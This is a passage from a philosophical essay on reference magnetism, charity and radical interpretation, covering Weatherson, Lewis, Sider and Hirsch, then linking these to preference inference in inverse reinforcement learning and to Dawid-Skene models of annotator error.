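The whale comparison helps Weatherson less than it seems to. On Schwarz's account, people needed only some biology to see that, by their own standards, "fish" didn't apply to whales. Someone who hears about Boris already has all the facts about the cow, the cutout and what Boris can see. If she still says that he doesn't know, it isn't clear which of her own standards she has failed to meet.

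Weatherson replies that if informed verdicts always fixed meanings, people couldn't make mistakes in logic. He imagines a group who accept that "If A then B" implies "If B then A". If their verdicts settled what they meant by "implies", they would be right about implication in their own sense of the word. This is a good objection to the idea that every verdict is correct, but it does less to show that the verdict about Boris is wrong. The group would probably change their minds when reminded that every dog is an animal but not every animal is a dog, whereas nobody has found a reminder that has the same effect in the Boris case.

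Weatherson also describes four claims about knowledge that many people find obvious: (1) two people with the same evidence know the same things; (2) we know a lot about the world around us; (3) some victims of massive deception have the same evidence as we do, but few true beliefs about their surroundings; and (4) whatever anyone knows is true. The first three imply that these victims know many false things about their surroundings, which contradicts the fourth. At least one claim is therefore false on any interpretation that keeps the ordinary logic of the sentences, so the conclusion that a community can be wrong about knowledge doesn't depend on naturalness. He suggests using naturalness to decide which claim is false, by finding out which three a fairly natural relation can satisfy.

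The premise that justified true belief is natural also has problems. Peter Klein suggested to Weatherson that justified true belief combines two rather different conditions. In the ordinary case, a person's belief is justified, in some sense, because it is true, as when Boris sees a real cow. In a Gettier case, the belief is justified and happens to be true. If "justified true belief" means "the first condition or the second", it resembles "horse or cow on a dark night". Weatherson finds this argument initially compelling, but says its conclusion would be surprising, because two of Lewis's accounts of naturalness seem to imply that combining two natural properties with "and" gives another natural property.

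Klein's point makes no difference on Lewis's other measure, the length of a definition. "Justified", "true" and "belief" take the same number of words to define whether or not the people who satisfy them have much in common. So although the two measures were supposed to agree, a defender of the analysis can call justified true belief natural because its definition is short, while Klein can call it unnatural because its instances are not much alike.

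Some rivals may also be more natural than Weatherson's argument allows. Timothy Williamson proposes that knowledge is the most general mental state that a person can have only towards truths. Weatherson accepts that if this is correct and the notions it uses are natural, knowledge is fairly natural too, whether or not anyone can analyse it into simpler conditions. Williamson's proposal doesn't require us to say that Boris knows. If it succeeds, "knows" can mean something natural that also fits people's verdicts, which leaves little reason to correct them.

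The failure to find a short analysis of knowledge doesn't show that justified true belief is the nearest natural property. "Knows" may mean something unnatural, as Weatherson thinks "blue" and "coin" do. He resists this because people treat disagreements about knowledge as genuine, but are often happy to say that two people who disagree about whether a patch is blue mean different things by the word. That is evidence of how people regard "knows", but a philosopher who thinks they misjudge the Boris case can't be sure that they are right to treat disagreements about knowledge as genuine.

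Weinberg and Crowley (2009) argue in *Loose Constitutivity and Armchair Philosophy* that Weatherson's method is difficult to use in practice. A philosopher has to tell which of two analyses is more natural just by thinking about them, without a canonical list of natural properties to check them against. The brevity of "justified true belief" proves little about how natural the analysis is, since we don't know how long it would take to define "justified" in more basic terms.

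### Verdicts in different cultures

Weatherson assumes that everyone shares the verdict about Gettier cases, although he mentions a 2001 report by Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich that not everyone does. Mallon, Machery and colleagues write in *Against Arguments from Reference* (2009) that the 2001 study found systematic differences between cultures in judgments about knowledge. (Nichols and Stich co-authored both papers.) The finding is doubtful for Gettier cases, because Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan retested the study's Gettier story and reported in 2015 finding no difference between cultures.

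If two communities did disagree about Boris, and verdicts alone fixed meanings, each would be right in its own sense of "knows". Weinberg and Crowley explain that this needn't follow on Weatherson's theory, because two different sets of verdicts may both be closest to the same natural property. The communities would then be talking about the same thing, and one of them would be wrong. But if there were several equally natural properties nearby, even a small difference in verdicts could mean that the communities were talking about different properties.

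Mallon and colleagues make a broader criticism of arguments that draw conclusions about the world from a theory of reference. They describe a 2004 study led by Edouard Machery, which gave American participants and students at the University of Hong Kong versions of a story by Kripke, in which Gödel stole his famous proof from a man called Schmidt. The Americans were more likely to judge, as Kripke does, that "Gödel" would still refer to the thief. Mallon and colleagues conclude that philosophers should give up arguments from theories of reference, because the judgments that support those theories vary.

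Weatherson's argument has this form, since he moves from a theory of what words mean to the possibility that Boris knows. He also defends the theory partly by relying on judgments about cases, such as that people who called whales fish said something false. The 2004 study suggests that a theory of reference may be a weak basis for overruling a judgment that nearly everyone shares, though it concerned names and doesn't show that people disagree about whales.

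### Hirsch and Sider on whether there are tables

Hirsch (2005), in *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense*, uses charity to defend what a community says. He knows someone who insists that a drinking glass is a kind of cup. He leaves open whether she has a false belief about cups, because what she believes may depend on what "cup" means in the public language. He then imagines a community like ours except that everyone agrees with her. "Cup" in their language means roughly any vessel designed for drinking, so they are right when they say "A glass is a cup". Because the whole community agrees, there are no other speakers whose usage could make the sentence false.

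Hirsch thinks a whole community can be wrong. He gives the most weight to reports of what people perceive, and presumes that speakers rarely make simple conceptual mistakes. He also considers which claims they would withdraw. A friend of his claims that a ball thrown into the air lands at a much greater speed than it left the hand. A whole community that said this would still be wrong, because a few experiments would get them to withdraw it. By these standards, the usual verdict on Boris is probably true, because it is a simple judgment about how to apply a familiar word, and people stand by it when they know everything about the case.

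Hirsch mainly discusses a dispute about ordinary objects. Some philosophers deny that there are tables. They accept that there are particles "arranged tablewise", but deny that the particles make up a further thing. Others believe that any objects make up a further thing, so the Eiffel Tower and the coins in your pocket together form one object. Hirsch thinks that a community that talked in either way would speak truly in its own language. But English speakers say that there are tables and don't normally count the tower and the coins as an object, so he concludes that common sense is right and that philosophers who deny it in English are wrong.

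In *Ontological Realism*, Sider (2009) argues that the parties to this dispute don't disagree about what "table" means. They agree on what something must be like to be a table, but disagree about whether anything is like that. They would also disagree about a world with just two particles, where one side would count two things and the other would count three, the third being the object the particles make up. So if the two sides mean different things by any expression, it must be "there is".

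We can easily find strange meanings for "there is". Sider imagines a madman who has an opinion about everything, never contradicts himself, and believes that the moon is made of green cheese. We could interpret every sentence as saying that the sentence is true according to this man. "There is" would still obey the usual rules of logic. For Sider, the important question is whether one meaning of "there is" matches the structure of the world better than the others.

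If a whole community does misapply "knowledge", Sider has a reply to Hirsch. Naturalness can outweigh charity, so "there is" may have the natural meaning even if that makes common remarks false. Whether there are tables would then depend on whether particles arranged tablewise make up a further thing. Sider's reply requires only that a whole community could say "There are tables" and be wrong, so he doesn't have to deny that there are tables.

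If there are no tables, ships or mountains, a large part of what people say every day is false. This would be a much larger error than the one Weatherson describes, because if Boris knows, people have been wrong about only a few unusual cases. Weatherson says that a theory may be reformist but not revolutionary, and that a theory is false if it contradicts nearly all our intuitions. Sider could reply that people who say there is a table still get something right, because there are particles arranged tablewise in front of them. But Hirsch can use the same fact to explain why "There is a table" is true in English.

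### How strong the pull of naturalness could be

Weatherson and Sider both need naturalness to outweigh some of what people say. *Reference Magnetism* distinguishes three views of how strongly naturalness affects meaning. On the weak view, naturalness only breaks ties between meanings that fit use equally well. It can rule out quus, but it can't overturn the verdict that Boris doesn't know, because that verdict is part of the use of "knows". On this view, a community is therefore practically infallible about simple cases that it fully understands.

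On the strong version, a word always means the most natural candidate. Suppose red were a far more natural property than any other colour. Every colour word would then mean red, and someone who said "That book is blue" would be saying that it was red. Yet her listeners would come to believe that the book was blue, look for a blue book, and complain if they found a red one. Nothing in their behaviour would support the claim that they had all misunderstood their own word.

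Weatherson and Sider need something in between. *access to reference magnets bitter pill* (2017) describes this kind of view as letting an interpreter attribute slightly more false beliefs to people for the sake of a more natural meaning. It's hard to say how many more. The same discussion reports an objection by Tim Button and Jared Warren, who ask how people could recognise natural properties well enough to know when only one is available for a word to refer to. A community unsure what "knows" means has no teacher to ask, as a pupil learning "minus" does.

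Warren also argues more directly that naturalness doesn't affect reference. He assumes for the sake of argument that some properties are more natural than others, but argues that their supposed pull on reference is arbitrarily weak, and that the best explanation of this weakness is that the pull doesn't exist.

*Epistemological Naturalness* (Drobňák 2017) discusses an example of Schwarz's in which a community eats only root vegetables and one rare kind of mushroom, and calls both "food". Root vegetables by themselves are a much more natural class, but it would be absurd to tell these people that the mushroom isn't food in their sense of the word. Now suppose that they eat it at one meal in ten, then one in a thousand, then once in a lifetime. As long as they would still firmly call it food, it seems that they would be right. If this holds however rarely they eat the mushroom, the simplest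 explanation is that naturalness has no effect on what their word applies to.

The strongest reply is that we can't measure naturalness's pull on reference by counting meals. These people would cook the mushroom, serve it to guests and correct anyone who said it wasn't food. Those dispositions are a large part of how they use the word, even if they seldom act on them. The reply can also compare naturalness with simplicity, which *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference* (Williams 2010) connects with reference magnetism. Scientists give up a simple theory when clear evidence contradicts it, but simplicity still helps them choose between theories that fit the evidence equally well. Naturalness could likewise give way whenever use is clear and still explain why "plus" doesn't mean quus. Anyone who thinks naturalness has no pull must explain the meaning of "plus" in another way.

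This reply may save Lewis's answer to Kripke's sceptic, but it doesn't help Weatherson much. People are as firm about Boris as the imagined community is about its mushroom. They would say the same of anyone in his position, and correct a student who disagreed. If firm dispositions are enough to make the mushroom food, they should also make it true that Boris doesn't know. Weatherson could say that "knows" is different because people treat disputes about it as having a right answer. But they might treat a dispute about whether the mushroom is food the same way.

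## Beliefs and desires fitted to whatever a person does

A person can say something false without having a false belief about the matter. An English tourist in Madrid who has just spilled her wine says "Estoy embarazada", thinking it means "I'm embarrassed", when it actually means "I'm pregnant". Her sentence is false because she is trying to speak the same Spanish as everyone else, but she is right about how she feels.

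To trace a false sentence to a false belief, an interpreter has to know what the speaker believes, and the content of that belief can't depend on whether it makes the speaker right. If we could interpret people as believing whatever is true in their circumstances, no one would have false beliefs, just as no one would say anything false if words could mean anything. Lewis thought an account of meaning should start with beliefs and desires and then move to language, so what gives a belief its content matters a great deal on his view.

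### Solving for Karl's mind

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, but nothing yet about his mind. We know how he moves, what light and sound reach him, and what every particle in his body does and would do. From this we have to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis is asking how the physical facts about Karl settle the facts about his mind, and what principles connect the two, rather than how anyone could do this in practice.

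He proposes six principles, which he regards as an orderly statement of common sense about people. Under the rationalization principle, we should credit Karl with beliefs and desires that give him good reasons for what he does. In terms of decision theory, no alternative open to him should have a higher expected value than what he does.

Lewis here gives a more exact version of the sophisticated principle of charity described earlier, which allows for reasonable mistakes. A single method of reasoning should lead roughly from our evidence to our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to his, and a single set of basic values should roughly account for our desires and his. The match is only rough because people's training differs. Karl may never have learned to distrust hasty generalisations, or he may have learned to like raw eel.

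The other four principles concern language. Suppose "Ionlay!" is true in Karl's language when a lion is present. The principle of truthfulness requires that Karl want to avoid saying it unless there is a lion, and that he believe there is one when he hears others say it. The remaining principles require that his sentences get their meanings by reasonably simple rules, that his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say, and that they are the same beliefs whether we state them in his language or ours.

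If Karl reasonably takes a large dog at dusk for a lion and shouts "Ionlay!", he has followed the convention and said something false.

### One umbrella, two explanations

A man carries an umbrella on a day that stays dry. We can explain this in at least two ways, using made-up numbers for his credence in rain (how strongly he believes it will rain, from 0 to 1) and for how much he values having the umbrella. Leaving it at home is worth 0 to him.

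| | Credence in rain | Value of the umbrella in rain | Value in the dry | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading A | 0.8 | 10 | −2 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−2) = 7.6 |
| Reading B | 0.2 | −2 | 10 | 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 10 = 7.6 |

Carrying the umbrella makes equal sense on both readings. On A, he is fairly confident of something false. On B, he rightly expects a dry day and has a strange desire to carry an umbrella only in dry weather.

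We can't use naturalness to choose between the two readings, because both use the same two kinds of weather and neither kind is gerrymandered. Stalnaker (2004) argues more generally in *Lewis on Intentionality* that we can make almost any beliefs fit a person's behaviour by adjusting the desires, and that this doesn't seem to require the unnatural contents that Lewis wants to exclude. Schwarz discusses Lewis's example of a woman who orders mushroom soup. She may want soup, or she may want a saucer of mud and believe that ordering soup will get her one, and mud is hardly less natural than soup.

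Observing more of the man's behaviour would help decide between A and B. On A, he takes the umbrella whenever his credence in rain is above 1/6, and on B whenever it is below 5/6, so the two readings agree over a wide range. But if he looks out and sees that it is already raining, the umbrella is worth 10 to him on A and −2 on B, so he takes it on A and leaves it behind on B. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis says that an interpretation of someone's attitudes fits only if it accounts for what the person would do after any course of evidence. By that standard, what the man does when he sees the rain rules out one of the two readings.

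An interpreter who has seen only this one act has to use background knowledge to judge which beliefs and desires are reasonable. If the forecast was for rain, most of us would have expected rain and wanted to stay dry, so charity favours A. But if we learn that he bought an expensive silk umbrella yesterday and wants to show it off without getting it wet, B becomes quite plausible.

### A reading that depends on what he never finds out

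Lewis has a more powerful way of constructing rival interpretations. He calls two possible worlds equivalent for a person if the person has the same evidence and behaves the same way in both. Suppose we take an interpretation that fits and swap the credences and values it gives to equivalent worlds. On Lewis's simplified definition of fit, the new interpretation fits just as well, because the swap doesn't change the expected value of anything the person could do.

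We can't exchange rain for dry weather in every case, since the man would usually notice which it was. But suppose the forecast was for rain in the afternoon, and a colleague drove him home from an underground car park, so he never found out that the afternoon was dry. That morning, he thought it 90% likely that he would find out what the afternoon's weather was, whether or not it rained. We can also assume that he likes to be prepared, so the umbrella's value to him depends only on the weather. Reading C is the same as reading A, except that rain and dry weather are exchanged in the cases where he never finds out which it was.

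| The afternoon | Credence on A | Value on A | Credence on C | Value on C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rain, and he finds out | 0.72 | 10 | 0.72 | 10 |
| Dry, and he finds out | 0.18 | −2 | 0.18 | −2 |
| Rain, and he never finds out | 0.08 | 10 | 0.02 | −2 |
| Dry, and he never finds out | 0.02 | −2 | 0.08 | 10 |

The expected value of carrying the umbrella is again 7.6 on both readings. The readings differ once he is in the car and realises that he won't find out. On A, he is then 80% confident that it rained, which is wrong. On C, he is 80% confident that it stayed dry, which is right.

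He might tell his colleague "I expect it rained this afternoon", but this doesn't refute C if we work out what his words mean from what he believes. We can take "rain" to cover rain that he finds out about and dry weather that he doesn't find out about, which makes his remark correct too.

Naturalness does count against reading C. Lewis says that a charitable interpreter will presume that people believe things to be green rather than grue, and that they have a basic desire for long life, rather than for long life unless they were born on a Monday and, in that case, life for an even number of weeks. A desire to have an umbrella when it is raining and one knows it, or when it is dry and one doesn't know it, is of the same unnatural kind. Lewis thinks this presumption is part of what makes it true that someone has one desire and not another, rather than a discovery about human psychology or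 a bold guess by the interpreter.

Schwarz thinks that we can exclude such readings by common sense, without a general principle about naturalness. He describes a woman who wants mushroom soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. This desire is even more unusual than a desire for mud, so the assumptions about people that exclude the desire for mud should exclude this one too. Likewise, we can assume that people don't expect the weather to be different whenever they don't hear about it. Lewis can reply that we would need a great many assumptions of this kind, and that his principle explains what they have in common. But on Lewis's view physics ultimately determines which properties are natural, and Schwarz doubts that common sense makes physics the final authority on what people want.

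### The bubble puzzle

Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, develops Lewis's argument into what he calls the bubble puzzle. Karl sees a pile of banknotes, out of reach, on the far end of a seesaw. He hits the near end to send the notes up where he can catch them. The obvious explanation is that he believes he lives in a normal world and would rather be rich than poor in it. The rival explanation is that he believes things behave normally only inside a bubble a few hundred miles across, and would rather be rich than poor in a world like that. On the rival explanation, he gives almost no credence to normal worlds, so what he wants in them doesn't matter.

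The bubble must include everything Karl perceives and everything he directly does. The puzzle arises even though Williams lets the interpreter describe these in ordinary terms, for example by saying that Karl sees a seesaw and chooses to hit it.

Reading C removed an error from the man with the umbrella. The bubble reading instead makes Karl wrong about almost everything outside his own region. But if neither explanation is better than the other, we might conclude that Karl definitely believes only what they have in common, which is about the inside of the bubble. He would then have no definite beliefs about distant galaxies and couldn't be wrong about them. Williams describes a sceptic who goes further and holds that the thought "There is sealing wax on that envelope" is true as long as the thinker has the right sort of experiences. On that view, a person fooled by red plastic hasn't made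 a mistake.

Williams adds that Lewis's argument works on one theory of rational choice but fails on the one Lewis himself accepted, although Williams thinks the argument can be generalised. The example of the man in the car shows how the theory of choice can matter. Suppose his colleague offers him an even bet that it rained that afternoon, which they will settle by looking it up. Under reading A, he thinks that rain is 80% likely, so he accepts. Under reading C, he thinks that rain is 80% likely if he finds out whether it rained and 20% likely if he doesn't.

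Some theories evaluate an act by what the person would expect on learning that he had done it. On these theories, since betting means finding out, he should accept the bet on reading C as well, so the bet can't distinguish the two readings. Lewis favoured a causal theory, which evaluates an act by what it would cause. A bet can't change the weather on an afternoon that is over, so if the man didn't expect to bet, he should rely on his present figure of about 20% and refuse. The bet then distinguishes the readings, unless we also credit him with the belief that betting changes past weather.

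Lewis knew that his sketch left out the causal side of choice. He conjectured that perverse interpretations would survive if he included it, but he didn't prove this. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* (2023) defends Lewis's theory of interpretation more broadly and traces several common objections to misunderstandings of how it is supposed to work.

### Where error comes in

A man said "It's going to rain today" and then left home with his umbrella. Lewis's readers agree that he was wrong but disagree about what role naturalness had in making him wrong.

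If Lewis was a reference magnetist, then on his view naturalness directly affects what a word refers to. It helps make "rain" refer to rain, so the sentence is false because no rain fell, and we can conclude this without knowing what the man believed. Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride attribute a view of this kind to Lewis. They argue that his early work explained only the truth conditions of whole sentences, and that *Putnam's Paradox* added an account of what individual words refer to.

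In *Lewis on magnetism*, Schwarz replies that this gives naturalness the wrong role. If conventions already determine when each sentence is true, choosing natural referents for the words can't make any true sentence false. But Lewis introduced the naturalness constraint in answer to Putnam so that some sentences people accept could be false.

Schwarz thinks that Lewis was answering Putnam on Putnam's terms, and that in Lewis's own view naturalness constrains beliefs and desires, which then affect what words mean. He finds a direct role for naturalness in Lewis's account of language only for sentences too long for anyone to use, which get their meanings from the most natural extension of the rules for shorter ones. Schwarz considers the best evidence against his interpretation to be a footnote to a 1993 paper, where Lewis wrote that some things are by nature more eligible than others "to be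 referents or objects of thought", but he finds it far from conclusive.

Weatherson also thinks that naturalness affects what words mean only indirectly. Naturalness affects what it is reasonable to believe on given evidence and therefore, through charity, what people do believe. Their beliefs then help to settle what their sentences mean. On this account, the man with the umbrella was wrong because the forecast was wrong. It was reasonable to expect rain, so he expected it and used the conventional sentence to say so. Schwarz could explain the error in much the same way without naturalness, using the common-sense assumption that people generally trust forecasts.

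Weatherson's account also suggests an answer to a question that Stalnaker raises. When we interpret a sentence, we can ask whether each word stands for something natural, but Stalnaker finds it unclear how the constraint applies when all we have is a person's behaviour. Weatherson would ask how much evidence a belief needs. It takes less evidence to believe reasonably that all emeralds are green than that they are all grue. He points out that this difference can't be a matter of similarity between things. Everything in a world where all emeralds are green has the property of being in such a world, but sharing that property doesn't make a puddle and an emerald alike. The example supports his doubt that physics supplies the kind of naturalness that bears on meaning.

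Both accounts are better at explaining reasonable mistakes than unreasonable ones. Suppose the forecast was for sunshine and the sky was clear, but the man still took his umbrella and said it was going to rain. Charity counts against attributing that belief to him, so an interpreter might look for signs that he is joking or has an odd desire instead. Lewis can say that charity is only a presumption, which enough evidence from the man's behaviour will outweigh.

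He can also consider people other than the man. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, admits that he had stated the problem about Karl in an "unduly individualistic" way, and Weatherson and Schwarz both note that he wanted to interpret people as members of a kind. If the man's state usually follows signs of rain and usually makes people prepare for rain, it may count as a belief in rain even when it has no good cause in him.

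### Irrationality or unusual goals

Lewis's problem arises in practice when engineers want a machine to learn people's goals from their behaviour. The usual technique, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for goals that would make a person's behaviour sensible. It often assumes that people do what is best for them, or that they do so with random lapses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that people also err systematically, and that a method that treats mistakes as random will infer the wrong goals from repeated ones. The same difficulty arose with the pupil who gave the same wrong answer twice.

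They separate a person into two parts. A reward function records how much each action in each situation is worth to the person. A planner is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including any biases and false beliefs. Together the two parts produce a policy, which is what the person would do in every situation. An observer who knows the whole policy can learn nothing more by watching the person, but still has to infer the reward function and the planner from it.

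Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof takes one line, because we can always choose a planner that produces this policy whatever the person wants. We therefore can't infer anything about a person's goals from their behaviour alone.

Results of this kind often stop mattering once we prefer simpler explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this one still matters. Suppose the man takes an umbrella exactly when rain is forecast. Here are five ways to divide that policy into wants and planning.

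| What he wants | How he acts on it | How often he goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To stay dry without carrying things needlessly | Sensibly, but he trusts a forecast that is sometimes wrong | Sometimes |
| Nothing | He would do this whatever he wanted | Never |
| To do exactly what he does, for its own sake | He always does what he most wants | Never |
| To avoid doing exactly what he does | He always does what he least wants | Always |
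| To get wet, or else to carry things needlessly | As a sensible person with the opposite wants would | Usually |

The second, third and fourth rows are degenerate, meaning that they just restate the policy, and they take very little to describe once we have the policy. Suppose the shortest computer program that describes everything the man would do is a million bits long. We can work out the policy from any division into wants and planning by a simple step, so no description of such a division can be much shorter than a million bits. If adding "and this is exactly what he wants to do" takes 50 extra bits, the third reading is within about 50 bits of the shortest possible. A preference for simplicity therefore gives us no significant reason to reject it.

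Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible reading in the first row is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the size of each of a person's biases and when each operates. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be greater for chocolate than for wine. Judgments about what is rational also differ between cultures, and can change when someone hears a new argument. These points suggest that the description is long, but they don't prove it. The practical conclusion doesn't depend on the conjecture, because even if the sensible reading were as short as possible, simplicity would at best give a tie. The first and fifth readings are nearly tied in any case, since reversing both the wants and the planning of the first to get the fifth takes only a few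 more bits.

Their measure of simplicity differs slightly from Lewis's. It adds the length of the wants to the length of the planning, so it doesn't matter which part contains the complicated material. Lewis's constraint applies to the wants. In the third and fourth rows, the man's desire concerns a miscellaneous list of actions in every possible situation, much like the list of 200 boats, so naturalness counts against both. It doesn't count against the second row, where he has no desires, or the fifth, since getting wet is as natural as staying dry.

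Lewis needs his other principles to exclude the second and fifth. The rationalization principle excludes the fifth, because people generally do what serves their desires. It doesn't exclude the second, because if a man wants nothing, whatever he does is as good as any alternative. The principle of charity excludes the second, because under it we presume that he wants some of the things we want.

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like these normative. They conclude that a machine needs some of them and can't learn them just by watching people. They also note that people often agree about who is being irrational, which suggests that people share such assumptions. Lewis would accept this, because he thinks his principles help define what beliefs and desires are. The hard part for an engineer is stating the assumptions precisely enough for a machine to use. Armstrong and Mindermann mention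 a promising early attempt, a program that starts with a model of a nearly rational person and adjusts it to fit someone with systematic biases.

### From conduct to assertion

Assertion is also an action, so the first theorem applies to it. Even if we know what a weather forecaster's words mean and what he would say in every situation, his behaviour is compatible with any goals. He may be trying to inform people but sometimes making mistakes, or trying to deceive them but often failing.

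If we also have to work out what his words mean, even more interpretations are possible. We could say that each of his sentences is true in exactly the situations in which he would say it. Once we have described his policy, this interpretation takes very little to add, and it makes him right every time. Armstrong and Mindermann don't discuss meaning, but their argument about simplicity seems to apply here too.

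The forecaster's listeners take umbrellas when he says that it will rain. This would be odd if they learned only that he was in a situation in which he says such things, so their behaviour makes that reading less attractive. Weatherson gives a similar reason for thinking that O'Leary was talking about beer. But listeners have policies too, and we could redescribe those in the same way, so their behaviour helps only if we assume that they want to stay dry and choose sensible ways of doing so.

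Error is still easier to find in assertions than in goals. Once a community has settled what "rain" means, we can look outside and see that a forecast of rain was false, but we have no comparable way to check whether a person really has the goal we attribute to him. It remains uncertain whether the forecaster believed what he said. If he brought an umbrella to work, we would normally conclude that he did, because we assume that he doesn't want to carry one when it's dry.

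## Annotators and trainers whose answers are sometimes wrong

People who collect answers often have no independent way to check them. Suppose three clinicians each record a patient's answer to the same question, and one record differs from the other two. Somebody made a mistake, but the patient has gone home and nobody can say who it was. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, presented a statistical model that estimates how often each observer is wrong even when the true response is unavailable. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model a workhorse of crowdsourcing, where many annotators label the same pictures or texts.

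### Error rates without an answer key

In the model, each question has a true label that nobody observes, much like the truth variables in the Scientist AI design described in the next section. Each annotator has an error table listing how likely that person is to give each answer for each true label. The model also assumes that the annotators' answers are independent once the true label is fixed, so one person's mistake on a question doesn't make another person's more likely. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls this independence the key assumption.

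Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 80% of the time, and "yes" is the correct answer to half of the questions. On one question, Ann and Ben say "yes" and Cal says "no". These answers have a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 if the correct answer is yes, and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 if it is no. The probability that the correct answer is yes is therefore 0.128 ÷ (0.128 + 0.032) = 0.8, so Cal is probably wrong.

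That calculation starts from known error rates. Dawid and Skene's method estimates the rates and the labels together by alternating between two steps. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), which advises researchers who use language models as annotators, gives formulas for both. In simplified notation:

P(label *k*) ∝ (how common *k* is) × (the product, over annotators, of the chance of that annotator's answer if the label is *k*)

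chance that an annotator answers *a* if the label is *k* = (sum of P(label *k*) over questions where the annotator answered *a*) ÷ (sum of P(label *k*) over all questions)

On 1,000 questions, we would expect the three annotators to be unanimous on 520 and to split two to one on 480. We can start by treating the majority as always right. Each annotator then counts as right on the 520 unanimous questions and on 320 of the split ones, for an estimated accuracy of 84%. This is too high, because the majority is sometimes wrong. If each annotator is 84% accurate, the majority in a two-to-one vote has only a 0.84 probability of being right. Using probabilities like this in place of the majority's verdicts lowers the estimated accuracy to 81.1%. The next round lowers it to 80.3%, and the estimates eventually settle at 80%.

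The method works because how often annotators agree depends on how accurate they are. Two people who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of questions, since both are right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. But two people who are right 95% and 70% of the time also agree on 68%. A third annotator removes this ambiguity. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two annotators, both language models, and used 400 human labels to set the starting estimates.

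The model can also assign a low probability to the majority's answer. Suppose Ann is right 99% of the time, and Ben and Cal only 60%. Ben and Cal each agree with Ann on 59.8% of questions but with each other on only 52%, and these rates show that Ann is the most accurate. If she then says "no" and the others say "yes", the probability that she is right is about 98%.

### Swapping the two classes

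Now suppose that the questions we took to have the answer yes really have the answer no, and vice versa. Ann, Ben and Cal are then each right only 20% of the time. On the ordinary reading, the chance that Ann and Ben say "yes" and Cal says "no" is 0.064 from the questions whose answer is yes plus 0.016 from the others. On the swapped reading, it is 0.016 plus 0.064. Every possible set of answers has the same probability on both readings, so we can't tell which is correct, however many more answers we collect from the annotators.

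Naturalness doesn't settle which reading is correct either, because both readings divide the questions into the same two groups and differ only in which group they label "yes". Armstrong and Mindermann's example, which reverses both a person's wants and their planning, has the same structure. We can choose between the readings by assuming that people are mostly right, which is a numerical version of Davidson's principle of charity.

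Statisticians build this assumption into the starting point of the estimation. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) starts with error tables in which annotators almost always give the right answer, and explains that this encodes a belief that most of them are consistent. This starting point also avoids label switching, where the estimation settles on the swapped classes. Starting every label at 50% doesn't work, because every annotator then appears to be answering at random, and in our example the next round puts every label back at 50%. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) therefore starts from the majority vote.

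In our example, the only charity needed is to assume that Ann is right more than half the time, because Ben and Cal usually agree with her. The model could even handle a fourth annotator who misread the instructions and pressed "no" for yes. He would agree with each of the others on only 32% of questions, and the model would estimate his accuracy at 20%. We couldn't tell from his error table whether he had false beliefs or had mixed up the buttons. Davidson raised the same question with his example of the ketch.

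### One class for each pattern of answers

Three annotators can give eight different patterns of answers to a yes-or-no question. Suppose there are eight hidden classes, one for each pattern. For example, one class contains just the questions to which Ann and Ben say "yes" and Cal says "no". The class then determines each annotator's answer. We can take Ann's "yes" to mean that the question belongs to one of the four classes where she says "yes", and interpret Ben and Cal in the same way. On this interpretation, nobody is ever wrong, and the 480 split votes are not disagreements, because the three annotators mean different things by "yes".

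Charity can't exclude this reading, just as it couldn't exclude the list of 200 boats. The restriction to two classes does exclude it, and so makes it possible for annotators to be wrong. We then use charity to decide which of the two classes is the yes class, and therefore which annotators are wrong on a split vote. We could also assume that all three annotators mean the same thing by "yes", because they belong to one linguistic community. Somebody would then have to be wrong on every split vote, but we would still need charity and the restriction to two classes to say who.

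Restricting the number of classes resembles Lewis's constraint, since it rejects classes devised to fit what people said. But it limits only how many classes there are, regardless of whether the questions in a class have anything in common. With three annotators, a two-class model is no simpler than one with a class for each pattern of answers. The two-class model needs seven numbers, one for how common yes is and two for each annotator, and the frequencies of the eight patterns also take seven. With ten annotators, the two-class model needs 21 numbers and the model with a class for each pattern needs 1,023. If 21 numbers correctly predict how often each of the 1,024 patterns occurs, that is good evidence that the annotators are responding to something in common.

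The hidden classes that a model infers from annotators' answers may not match the true ones. Suppose annotators say whether each of 1,000 photographs shows a horse. There are 500 horses, 400 cows in daylight and 100 cows on dark nights, and each annotator says "yes" to 80% of the horses, 80% of the cows in the dark and 20% of the cows in daylight. Two hidden classes fit these answers perfectly, but one of them combines the 500 horses with the 100 cows in the dark. The model therefore estimates that each annotator is 80% accurate, when each is right about only 74% of the photographs. Comparing annotators with one another can reveal one annotator's errors, but not a mistake that they all make in the same way.

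*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* describes GLAD, an extension of the model that lets questions differ in difficulty. GLAD gives each annotator an ability α and each question a value β, which is higher for easier questions. The chance of a correct answer is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−αβ)), which is 88% if α is 2 and β is 1. If β can be negative, the model can represent a common misconception. With β at −1, the same annotator is right only 12% of the time. But we can then reverse the correct answer to any single question, change the sign of its β, and leave the probability of every recorded answer unchanged. To prevent this, we would have to assume that people tend to be right on each individual question, which rules out misconceptions in advance.

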